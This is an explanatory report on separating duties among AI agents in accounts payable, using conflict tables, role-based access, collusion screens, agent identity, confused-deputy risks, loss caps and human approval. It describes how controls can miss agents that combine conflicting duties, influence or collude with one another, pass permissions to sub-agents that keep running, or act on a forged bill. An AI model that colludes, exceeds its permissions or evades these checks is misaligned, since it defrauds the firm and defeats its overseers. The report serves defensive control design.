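Matching does not conflict with any other duty because it compares documents that other people produced, namely the purchasing department's order and the warehouse's delivery record. If the party that does the matching could also edit delivery records, the firm would have to list matching and editing as conflicting duties.

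Reconciliation conflicts only with release, because comparing the books with the bank statement exposes a payment that the releaser kept out of the books. It won't expose a false invoice that somebody entered, approved and paid, since that appears in both records. A more cautious firm might still keep the approver from reconciling, because the approver has an interest in old payments going unquestioned. The list of conflicts is a policy choice, and two competent controllers could draw it up differently.

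The firm's single agent holds all six steps, so it violates all seven rules.

A firm can miss even this conflict if it checks the names of roles and ignores what each role permits. Most business software groups permissions into roles, and administrators can declare two roles mutually exclusive so that no user may have both. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, distinguish this mechanism from its objective, which is that nobody can complete a sensitive task without the cooperation of some minimum number of users. Suppose an administrator gives the agent a single role called "payables automation" that contains all six permissions. Software that looks for forbidden pairs of roles will find none, because the agent has only one role.

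Li and colleagues also prove that software can quickly check whether users comply with a set of exclusive-role rules, but that checking whether those rules achieve their objective is computationally intractable in general. They show how to translate the second question into a standard logic problem that existing programs usually handle well in practice, which helps when a large firm has thousands of permissions rather than the six that a person could check by hand.

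### Conflicts spread across several systems

The table is also only as reliable as the list of permissions behind it. Suppose the example firm keeps vendor records in a purchasing system, uses its accounting software to enter, match and approve invoices, releases payments through the bank's website, and reconciles in a separate tool. Each system has its own access review.

The accounting software's review finds one conflict, between entering and approving. The agent has only one duty in each of the other three systems, so their reviews find no conflicts. Separate reviews therefore detect one of the seven conflicts and miss the combination of vendor records and release, which would let the agent divert a genuine payment.

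To find the other six, the firm has to combine the four permission lists and recognize that the four logins belong to the same agent. This is harder if the agent uses a shared account or borrows an employee's login.

The PwC article *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with four agents, each confined to one system. One agent closes sales, another records revenue, another buys services from outside suppliers, and another updates the sales staff's commissions. The agents pass every access review, but after nine months an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned. PwC advises testing for conflicts along the whole chain of a transaction and across all the agents involved.

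This scenario, about an unnamed company, fits the advice a little awkwardly. Nobody stole anything, and the company's main failure was not comparing each commission with the profit on the deal. A table of conflicting duties would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to list closing a sale and setting its commission as a conflict. The scenario is a better argument for following transactions from one system to the next.

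KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a workflow of agents can combine traditionally separate roles in a single process, and that the problem is worse when the agents share a model, because one flaw can affect them all at once. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) argues that, unless the design prevents it, an agent that directs other agents can initiate, authorize and record a transaction and also have custody of the assets. It adds that ordinary access reviews do not show what an agent can do through its tools. For payables, Uniqus would bar the invoice-processing login from editing vendor records and would require an authorization for each payment release that the agent proposing the payment could neither give nor alter.

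These warnings are practitioners' judgement. None of the three publications measures how often agents have combined conflicting duties or what it cost, and all three come from firms that sell advice on controls. Still, the one conflict out of seven shows that the warning about separate reviews follows from simple counting.

### Static and dynamic separation

A firm can enforce its table of conflicting roles in two ways. Under static separation, no party may hold two conflicting roles. Under dynamic separation, a party may hold both but may not use them together, for instance on the same invoice. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) sets out the main versions of separation of duty.

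Static separation is easy to check, because an auditor only has to read the list of permissions. But Simon and Zurko considered it too rigid for real organizations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. For example, in a payables team of three, somebody else has to approve invoices while the usual approver is on holiday.

The simplest dynamic rule lets a user hold two roles but not have both active at once. This would barely restrain an agent, which could enter an invoice in one role, switch to the other and approve the invoice, all within about a second. Li and colleagues regard such rules as a form of least privilege, and unsuitable for enforcing separation of duty even among people.

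Under a stronger rule, the software records who performed each action on an item and checks that history before allowing the next step. Two agents could then both have permission to enter and approve invoices, but whichever one entered invoice 1001 could not approve it. Simon and Zurko's history-based separation lets one user take several steps on an item where policy permits, as long as nobody completes the whole task alone.

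In payables, the software has to check both the invoice's history and who last edited the supplier's record. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details in March and releases a payment to that supplier in April. The April invoice has no record of the earlier change, so checking only the invoice's history would let the payment through. Simon and Zurko allow for this by applying their rule to a "collection of targets" as well as to a single one.

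Static separation can also fail over time. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with permission to authorize payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now authorize payment for his own order. The firm can prevent this by clearing Bob's open orders before changing his permissions, or by keeping a history of those orders. This gap may matter more for AI agents, because administrators may reassign them much more often than they reassign people.

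A history check can miss conflicts between agents' duties because it tracks actions by login. If the payables manager retires the agent that entered an invoice and creates a new one to approve it, the software treats the two logins as different parties.

Static separation seems the better default for agents. A firm can create another agent at little cost, which weakens the usual argument against static separation, that the firm has too few staff.

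### Dividing the work among four agents

Vendor records, invoice entry, approval and release all conflict with one another, so no two of them can share a holder, and the firm needs at least four holders.

Computer scientists call the general question the workflow satisfiability problem: whether a firm can assign every step to an authorized user without breaking any of its rules. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (2015) writes (s₁, s₂, ≠) for the rule that different users must perform steps s₁ and s₂. With V for vendor records, E for invoice entry, A for approval, P for releasing payment and R for reconciliation, the example firm has these seven rules:

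(V, E, ≠), (V, A, ≠), (V, P, ≠), (E, A, ≠), (E, P, ≠), (A, P, ≠), (P, R, ≠)

The problem is computationally hard in general, even when every rule is of this kind. It also gets more complicated when only certain users may do certain steps. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) works through a purchase-order process with eight users, each authorized for some of the steps, and five rules. One of the rules is that the same user may not sign and countersign the note recording that goods arrived. Six steps are few enough to solve by hand, and this allocation breaks none of the firm's rules:

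| Agent | Steps |
|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Maintain vendor records |
| Invoice agent | Enter invoice, reconcile to the bank statement |
| Approval agent | Match to order and receipt, approve |
| Payment agent | Release payment |

There are 12 ways to divide the six steps among four holders, since matching can go with any of the four main duties and reconciliation with any except release. In this arrangement, the agent doing the matching did not enter the invoice, so it may catch a wrong total. It would be sensible to add a fifth agent just for reconciliation.

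Adding agents helps only if the firm also takes permissions away from the original. Four copies of that agent, each with all six permissions, could each pay a false invoice alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority replication, as opposed to authority separation, and measures the difference by the size of the smallest group of parties that can bring about a given outcome. In its banking example, a case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone, so the size is one. If the bank also requires a payment reviewer's approval, it rises to two.

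At the example firm, the original agent could create a false supplier and pay it without help, so the number is one. The number stays at one with four copies of the agent and rises to four under the allocation above.

Both patterns occur in real products. Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding tools. In OpenAI's Codex, the assistant can start further assistants, each with the same authority as the original. In the default mode of Google's Gemini CLI, switching on a second model as a reviewer raised the average number of parties needed for an outcome from about 1.9 to 2.8. The researchers count each reviewer as a separate party, however independent or careful it is, so the increase means only that one more approval is necessary.

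### Counting by controlling person

Suppose the payables manager controls all four of the new agents. The manager can tell the supplier agent to add a false company, the invoice agent to enter its bill, the approval agent to accept the bill and the payment agent to pay it. This control brings back all seven conflicts, but an auditor who counts them by agent instead of by controlling person finds none.

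In 1997, Simon and Zurko addressed a simpler version of this problem, in which one person might have several logins. They proposed grouping each person's logins before checking for conflicts, because duties must be separated between users. An agent resembles an extra login for the manager who controls it. Unlike a login, an agent may refuse a dishonest instruction, but the manager can then reconfigure or replace it.

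To count this way, the firm lists everyone who can change or replace each agent, replaces the agent's name in the table with theirs, and recounts the conflicts. If several people can change an agent, its duties count towards each of them. An IT administrator who can edit all four prompts therefore has the same seven conflicts as the manager, even if nobody considers the administrator part of the payables team.

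Dividing control of the agents among more people reduces the number of conflicts:

| People controlling the four agents | Fewest conflicts left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

Adding a second person removes most of the conflicts, provided that each person controls two agents. If the payables manager keeps three agents and the treasurer takes only the payment agent, three conflicts remain.

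The number of conflicts does not measure how serious they are. Suppose the payables manager controls the supplier and invoice agents, and the treasurer controls the other two. Two conflicts remain, but the manager can't get a false bill paid unless the treasurer's agents accept it. If the manager controls the supplier and payment agents instead, there are still two conflicts, but the manager can redirect a genuine payment alone. A firm that can spare only two people should choose the first arrangement.

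### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Even with four people in control, the agents still pass work to one another, and one agent could steer another through what it passes on. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to screen for this. Least privilege limits what each agent can do directly, while "least autonomy" also accounts for what an agent might achieve through other agents it can influence.

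The theory starts by measuring how far apart two actions are within the firm. Parisel arranges the firm's resources as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, then departments, and individual files, queues and accounts at the bottom. Two actions are close if they affect resources in the same small department. They are far apart if the only thing that contains both resources is the company itself. The distance also increases if either resource is sensitive. In symbols, for actions a and b on different resources:

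d(a, b) = F × 1/2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, counting the company as depth 0. The second factor is 1/2 for resources in different top-level divisions, and falls to 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128 when D is 1, 2 and 3. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two resources. Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, while F can at most double it, so a difference in sensitivity never outweighs a difference of one level. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

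The next step is to draw the influence graph, which has a dot for each agent and an arrow from agent U to agent V if U might influence V. An arrow requires a point of contact, meaning that U can write to something V reads or the two can message each other. It also requires the potential influence, Φ(U → V), to be at least a threshold θ that the firm chooses. For contact through a shared resource, Φ is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For agents that exchange messages, Φ is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other, and Parisel assumes that the influence could run both ways.

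An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself plus everything that the agents it can reach by following arrows can do. If U has an arrow to V and V has one to W, then U's effective autonomy includes the actions of all three:

E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V) ∪ A(W)

Here A(U) is the set of actions that U has permission to take. The firm also sets a limit, τ, on the distance between any two actions within one agent's effective autonomy.

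Parisel then defines three conditions under which two agents could collude. Gates(U, V) means U can approve V's access to something, and U ⇝ V means a path of arrows leads from U to V.

- Authorization composition: U can approve V's access and can also influence V. In symbols, Gates(U, V) and U ⇝ V.
- Decision manipulation: U can approve V's access, and V can influence U. In symbols, Gates(U, V) and V ⇝ U. The party asking for permission can sway the party that grants it.
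- Cross-domain composition: U can influence V, and their effective autonomy reaches into two areas that the firm's policy keeps apart. In symbols, U ⇝ V, with E(U) touching area i and E(V) touching area j.

A system satisfies least autonomy if every agent stays within τ, the firm has explicitly permitted every arrow, and no two agents meet any of the three conditions. Parisel reports a single agent that can approve its own access separately, as a separation-of-duty problem, because collusion requires two agents. The example firm's original agent would fall into this category.

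Part of Parisel's finance example illustrates decision manipulation. A requesting agent writes market-risk reports in the Finance department and requests access to a restricted item. A deciding agent grants or refuses the request. The requester puts its evidence in a review queue that the decider reads, and the decider puts its answer in a decision queue that the requester reads. The decider can also read a deployment policy in Engineering.

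Finance and Engineering both belong to the Operations division, at depth 1, so the position factor is 1/8. The market-risk report and the deployment policy each have a multiplier of 1.75, so the requester's potential influence on the decider is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. Parisel sets the threshold θ at this value so that influence spanning Finance and Engineering counts. The graph therefore has an arrow from requester to decider. In the other direction, the decision queue and the restricted item are in the same small branch of Finance. The potential influence is 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014, which is below θ, so there is no arrow from decider to requester.

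The decider controls the requester's access, and the requester can influence the decider, so the pair meets the condition for decision manipulation. Each agent's effective autonomy spans a distance of 0.21875, well within the limit of 0.5 that Parisel chose for τ, so both agents would have passed if reviewed separately.

This result is a reason to examine the pair, but it doesn't show that either agent has done anything wrong. The theory is a deliberately conservative screen of permissions. It doesn't account for the order in which agents act or whether an approval is conditional, and it treats reading a file and deleting it as the same distance. The firm must supply the tree, the sensitivity labels, the approval powers and both thresholds, and a mistake in any of them changes the result. Parisel offers the worked example but no field test, so nobody knows how many real problems the screen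 would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

The choice of θ is a particular problem for payables. Suppose everything the example firm's four agents can read or write belongs to Finance, at depth 2 in Parisel's tree. The largest distance between any two of their actions is then 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625. This is below the θ of 0.21875, so the graph has no arrows between them, and the screen finds no possible collusion in the process where an invoice fraud would happen.

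The firm could lower the threshold θ until the arrows appear, but the screen would then flag ordinary handoffs. For example, the approval agent can authorize payments and passes its decisions to the payment agent, as it is supposed to, so the two would meet the condition for authorization composition. A high threshold, however, misses collusion within a department. At a low threshold, the screen would be most useful as a list of handoffs for a person to examine.

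Parisel's graph contains only agents, but a firm could add the people who control them. A prompt is a resource that the payables manager can write and an agent reads, which is enough for a point of contact. If θ is low enough, arrows run from the manager to all four agents, and the manager's effective autonomy includes all six payment steps, which matches the count by controlling person. Because the graph uses actual write permissions, it would also include people who can edit a prompt but aren't listed as the agents' official owners.

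## Giving agents identities and limited permissions

Dividing the payment steps among four agents protects the firm only if its software can tell the agents apart and block each one from actions outside its role. This depends first on the identity each agent uses to log in.

### Four ways for an agent to log in

The quickest way to give an agent access is often a shared service account, a login that several programs use and that belongs to no particular person. The account needs every permission that any of those programs needs, so an agent that only reads invoices may also be able to pay them. The programs often log in with an API key, which works like a password for software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A clerk who found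 the key could use it to pay a supplier, and the log would show only that the service account had made the payment.

An employee can instead let the agent use his or her own login, which gives it the same permissions as the employee. If the payables manager can't release payments, neither can an agent using that login. But the log attributes everything the agent does to the employee. A manager who approved a false invoice can blame the agent, and an honest manager can't show that a mistake was the agent's. Shared logins can also defeat maker-checker. If a clerk and an approver both give their logins to the same agent, it can enter an invoice under one name and approve it under the other, and the accounting system will record the steps as the work of two people.

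A separate identity gives each agent its own login and permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving each agent a separate identity with unique cryptographic keys. The firm can then give an agent less access than any employee has, and can switch off one agent without disturbing the rest. The log identifies the agent, but not necessarily the person who asked it to act. An employee with no right to change suppliers' bank details could ask an agent that has that right to do it, and the change would be logged under the agent's name.

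Delegated access records both the agent and the employee. It usually relies on a token, a digital pass that a program presents with its requests. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an exchange in which the agent sends the firm's authorization server its own credential and the employee's token. The server issues a new token that names the employee in one field and the agent in another. When the agent asks the accounting system to approve an invoice, the system can check the rights of both and log both names. A dishonest employee can no longer conceal their role by acting through the agent, or use permissions that only the agent has, but can still misuse permissions that both hold. For example, if a manager and the agent both have the right to approve invoices, the manager can still have the agent approve a false one.

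### The confused deputy

Users could get a program to misuse its permissions before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and, as it happened, Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

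The compiler had the right to change that file and the customer did not, but the compiler could not indicate whether it was writing on its own authority or the customer's. Hardy called a program in this position a confused deputy.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to agents, with the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. If R is the list of who may access what, the problem arises when:

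(employee, salary database) ∉ R, but (agent, salary database) ∈ R

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a dishonest employee who exploits this gap. A company gives an agent write access to all files so that it can install software updates. The employee, who is outside the IT group, asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. That scenario is invented, but *Agents of Chaos* documents actual cases of agents giving private emails to people who weren't their owners.

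The usual remedy is to allow only what both parties may do:

effective permissions = employee's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Suppose the payables manager's own login can match and approve invoices, while the agent's login can perform all six payment steps. When the agent acts for the manager, it can only match and approve invoices, and those two steps don't conflict. If the manager asks it to release a payment, the payment system blocks the request.

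This rule can be too strict. Tymshare's customers had no right to the statistics file either, so the rule would have stopped the compiler from keeping its statistics. A clerk who asks whether an invoice is a duplicate may likewise need the agent to search invoices that the clerk isn't allowed to read. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose which of two authorities to use for each file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. With capabilities, a customer could not have pointed the compiler at the billing file without already having access to it. The payables equivalent would be a single-use permit to pay invoice 1001, instead of a general right to pay any invoice whose number someone enters.

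The rule also can't limit the agent when no employee made the request. If an invoice arriving by email overnight triggers the agent, for example, the agent's own permissions are the only limit. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require the authority for every step to trace back to a human grant, here a standing grant from a named manager. That grant would identify who is responsible but wouldn't narrow what the agent can do. The firm therefore still needs to split conflicting duties among separate agents for unattended work.

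An agent can also lead another agent to misuse its permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission asking one that has it to act, and the second agent treating the request as a legitimate instruction. At the example firm, the invoice agent might read a new bank account number on a forged bill and ask the supplier agent to update the record. The vendor system would accept the change because the supplier agent's login permits it.

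### Official work on agent identity

The US government has not yet issued final guidelines on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to handle an agent's authority to act on someone's behalf, and how to link its actions to a human authorization.

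*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with a worked example built from commercial products.

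In the meantime, firms can use existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to give one program limited access to another. But *AI Identity* reports that the NIST project and industry guidelines identify the lack of a standard format for recording a chain of delegation as a serious gap. If the example firm's purchasing, accounting, banking and reconciliation systems come from different vendors, one may record both the employee and the agent while another records only the agent. An investigator would then lose track of the employee partway through the transaction.

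The six cyber security agencies recommend refusing any agent that isn't on a trusted register, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Releasing payments hardly fits that description, so a firm that followed the advice literally would leave that step to a person.

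### Where a firm can narrow access

A secure login establishes which agent is acting, but that agent can still have too much access. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the firm should decide what to allow each time an agent calls a tool, because a model's choice to make a call doesn't mean that it has the authority to do so. Software outside the model has to make that decision, because telling an agent in its prompt not to overpay doesn't prevent it from overpaying.

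The example firm could narrow its payment agent's access at five levels. The last concerns sub-agents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its work.

| Level | Rule for the payment agent | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | It sees the payment tool but not the vendor-record editor | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Permitted calls | It can create a payment but not delete the record of one | Hiding a payment |
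| Arguments | It can pay only an approved invoice, for the approved amount, to the account on file | Raising the amount or redirecting the money |
| Returned data | It learns whether two account numbers match, without seeing either | Copying suppliers' bank details |
| Inheritance | A sub-agent that looks for duplicates can read invoices but not pay them | Paying through a sub-agent |

Arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, matter most for payments. Surapani and colleagues note that an OAuth permission such as "email.send" lets an agent send email without specifying to whom. A permission to create payments can likewise leave the payee and the amount open. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry the details of a particular transaction, such as $5,000 to one supplier for invoice 1001. A manager who wants to steal then has to get a false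 invoice approved, because the agent can't send the money elsewhere.

When a firm checks permissions also matters. In another of the cyber agencies' scenarios, the company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker later takes over one of the agent's components and uses the old approvals to reach customers' accounts. If the firm checked permissions on every call, it could withdraw one with immediate effect.

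Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email, but does not forbid it from combining the two to send confidential documents to an outsider. This is the same problem that the table of conflicting duties addresses, but at the level of single tool calls. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation limits, which restrict what a series of permitted calls can add up to, as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field.

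An agent that starts a sub-agent can pass its permissions on to it. *Bounded Agents* distinguishes recording a delegation from limiting the permissions it passes on. A log might accurately show that the manager instructed the main agent and that the main agent started a sub-agent, even though the sub-agent holds all six payment permissions. Some tokens solve this by letting each holder add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single recipient, that later holders can't remove. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop later handoffs from widening permissions, although the initial choice of permissions may still depend on a model.

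*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further ways to restrict delegation. A firm can limit how many times authority may be passed from one agent to another, so that a sub-agent can't start sub-agents of its own. It can also require several people, such as the payables manager and the treasurer, to authorize a delegation. Delegations should also expire, because sub-agents can keep running after the main agent is stopped.

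### Choosing permissions task by task

Firms usually grant permissions by role because adjusting an employee's access for every task would take too much staff time. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and select the permissions before work begins. In September 2026, Noyan tested this idea in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*.

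The test used 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The full system granted a permission only if the department's role allowed it, the model predicted that the task needed it, and no rule forbade the combination.

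Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15. Restricting each department to its role's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding the model brought the reduction to 84.4%, which left an average of 4.85 points per task.

This reduction also blocked some work. The model alone withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the full system did so in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, withheld one in only 11% of tasks. But at the same settings it granted almost twice as much unnecessary access as the trained model, 1.12 points per task against 0.63. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that real use would require withholding a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that on average at least 90% of the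 grants of each permission had to be correct. No setting of either model met both conditions.

The rules against combinations made no difference while the trained model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the model to test the rules as a backup. They cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair, but the rules had removed one because the role included both. Checking what the agent does as it works should avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan has not yet tested that approach.

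All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would handle attempts to trick it. That matters at the example firm, where the manager may write the task description that the model reads. The manager may not need to lie, because "Pay invoice 1001" is an accurate description whether or not the invoice is genuine, and the model should respond by granting permission to pay. The model was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might do worse in a new one.

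A payables department probably doesn't need such a model. Its six steps hardly change from one invoice to the next, so someone can write the permission lists by hand. Selecting permissions task by task seems more useful for a general office assistant that drafts a contract in the morning and queries a sales database in the afternoon.

Noyan's figures also show the limits of least privilege. Only about 0.53 of the 4.85 points of exposure left per task came from unnecessary permissions. The rest, nearly nine-tenths, came from permissions that the tasks required, and no improvement in the model would remove it.

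### Capping the loss

An employee can misuse access that a task really needs, and least privilege does not prevent this. The payment agent has to be able to pay. But the firm can limit how much the agent pays before somebody checks:

maximum loss = daily payment limit × working days between checks

A $50,000 daily limit with a check every five working days exposes $250,000. A $20,000 limit with a daily check exposes $20,000.

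The example firm pays about 200 invoices each working day, worth $1 million in total, so neither limit could apply to all its payments. Suppose the limit covers only what the agent releases on its own, and a person releases the rest. At an average of $5,000 per invoice, the agent could release ten invoices a day under the higher limit and four under the lower one. The lower limit would therefore hold up six more legitimate payments a day until a person released them.

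To compare the costs, assume that each blocked payment takes a person ten minutes, each check takes half an hour, and staff time costs $50 an hour. Over 240 working days, the options look like this:

| Daily limit | Time between checks | Maximum loss | Extra staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Five working days | $250,000 | None |
| $50,000 | One working day | $50,000 | $4,800 |
| $20,000 | Five working days | $100,000 | $12,000 |
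| $20,000 | One working day | $20,000 | $16,800 |

Checking daily reduces the maximum loss by $200,000 for $4,800 a year. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a theft that reaches the maximum is above 2.4%. Lowering the limit as well saves at most another $30,000 and costs $12,000, so it would pay for itself only if that chance were above 40%. On these assumptions, the firm should check more often before it lowers the limit. Late payments would further weaken the case for the lower limit, since suppliers may charge fees or stop delivering. But the calculation ignores thefts that a lower limit might deter.

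The cap works only if the bank or the payment system enforces it and the manager can't raise it. It also has to apply to the agents' combined payments, because four copies of the payment agent, each with a $50,000 daily limit, could pay out $200,000 a day.

The formula assumes that every check succeeds, too. If each check independently has a probability q of exposing the theft, a thief who takes the full amount every time gets through an average of 1/q periods:

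average loss = daily limit × days between checks ÷ q

With a 50% chance of detection, the average loss under the $20,000 limit and daily check is $40,000. Comparing payments with the warehouse's own delivery records would be a better check than bank reconciliation, which doesn't expose false invoices.

A thief who submits one false invoice a month stays well below either limit, so the cap mainly protects the firm against large, fast thefts.

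Some permissions have no dollar amount to cap. For the right to change a supplier's bank details, for example, the firm could instead cap total payments to accounts that anyone has changed in the past month.

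## Requiring human approval

Under a loss cap, the payment agent can release small amounts alone, but a person must approve riskier payments. This approval protects the firm only if the payables manager can't choose the approver, write what the approver reads, or change the payment afterwards.

Under maker-checker, the agent prepares the work and a person checks it. Under dual authorization, the agent does not count as one of the two approvers. The example firm might use maker-checker for invoices above a set amount, and dual authorization for the largest payments and for changes to suppliers' bank details.

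The payment system has to enforce either rule. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that telling a model to seek approval did not work reliably, and that enforcement outside the model was far more effective. The example firm's payment system should therefore reject any instruction without a valid approval, whatever the agent's prompt contains.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

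On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. Although three people had approved the payment, the bank also sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money by mistake.

According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, the simplest way to make the payment in Citibank's loan software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Diverting the principal required changing three settings, but the person who entered the payment changed only one. A second person checked the entry and a senior manager approved it. All three people believed that one setting was enough.

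The manager approved the payment after the checker sent an email saying the principal would go to the internal account. The software then warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave, staff would have expected the same warning for a correct payment. A screen comparing the intended $7.8 million with the $900 million about to go out would probably have stopped the payment.

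Because all three shared one mistaken belief, the second and third reviewers added nothing. Adding approvers helps most when each one checks something different.

Recovering the money took more than two years. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could. In September 2022, an appeals court overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The judges held that such an unusual payment, made before Revlon's debt was due, should have alerted the lenders to a mistake, according to *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with all ten remaining lenders that December. These lenders were known financial firms with lawyers and fixed addresses, and a thief who receives a fraudulent payment is likely to be much harder to find.

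### Punjab National Bank

The Citibank reviewers were honest, but prosecutors allege that insiders at Punjab National Bank, a large, mostly government-owned Indian bank, deliberately bypassed the approval process for years.

*The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), Westminster Magistrates' Court's ruling on India's request to extradite the jeweller Nirav Modi, describes the proper procedure for issuing letters of undertaking. These are guarantees that let an importer borrow from a foreign bank. The importer applies with documents about the goods. The branch head approves the guarantee if the importer has enough agreed credit, or else requires a cash deposit of 110% of the amount. Branch staff then send the guarantee to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, and enter it in the core banking system so that their own bank knows what it may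 owe.

The two systems were not linked, so staff could send the SWIFT message without making the entry. The foreign bank would lend based on the message alone. Firstpost's *Punjab National Bank fraud case* reported that each SWIFT message was supposed to involve a maker, a checker and an authoriser. But the messaging system did not verify whether the branch head had approved the guarantee or whether the customer had any credit.

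According to the Court of Special Judge (C.B.I.) for Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), prosecutors allege that officials at one Mumbai branch of Punjab National Bank issued 1,214 guarantees for Modi's firms between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.73 billion. The officials allegedly issued them without agreed credit limits, full cash deposits or entries in the core system. New guarantees repaid the loans behind old ones, which kept the foreign banks from complaining. The last 150 left the bank with a loss of about $1 billion. In *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018), the Reserve Bank of India put the fraud at $1.77 billion and blamed employees' conduct and failed internal controls.

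These remain allegations. Modi's lawyers argued that the guarantees were an ordinary credit facility that the bank knew about. The judge at Westminster Magistrates' Court found this hard to reconcile with the missing entries and ruled that there was a case to answer, which is not a conviction. In March 2026, an English court refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal, according to *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026), a notice from Three Raymond Buildings, the chambers of India's barristers.

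The bank had several chances to find the guarantees. It should have charged 2.37 billion rupees in commission for the last 150 but collected less than 80 million. One of the accused officials, a deputy manager, returned the original application papers to Modi's staff, according to an employee who collected them. The branch's auditors reported nothing wrong.

In August 2016, India's central bank warned banks about a similar fraud elsewhere. It told them to consider linking SWIFT to their core systems and requiring a third approval for large transactions. Punjab National Bank postponed the link until a software upgrade. When the central bank followed up that October, a general manager falsely replied that staff sent SWIFT messages only after entering the transaction in the core system. The branch issued the last 150 guarantees between February and May 2017. Acting on the warning would have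 stopped those guarantees, though it might not have saved the full $1 billion, because the earlier loans would then have gone unpaid.

The deputy manager retired in May 2017. When Modi's firms asked for new guarantees in January 2018, other staff asked for a cash deposit, and the arrangement collapsed. This is a good argument for rotating approvers, as NIST suggests for dual authorization, because a scheme that depends on one person's cooperation is hard to continue once someone else takes the job.

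If the example firm records approvals in its accounting software but the bank's website accepts any payment sent with the agent's login, the agent could make a payment that no one has approved.

### Who may approve

The approver must not report to the person who controls the agent. If a manager controls the agent, a payables clerk who reports to that manager may depend on them for a pay rise or a reference. At Punjab National Bank, one employee was worried about six guarantees she had not managed to enter, but she told investigators that her supervisor had passed on a request to keep issuing guarantees without entering them.

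The person who asks an agent to prepare a payment is also, in substance, its maker, and so can't approve it either. The firm can express the rule as a subtraction:

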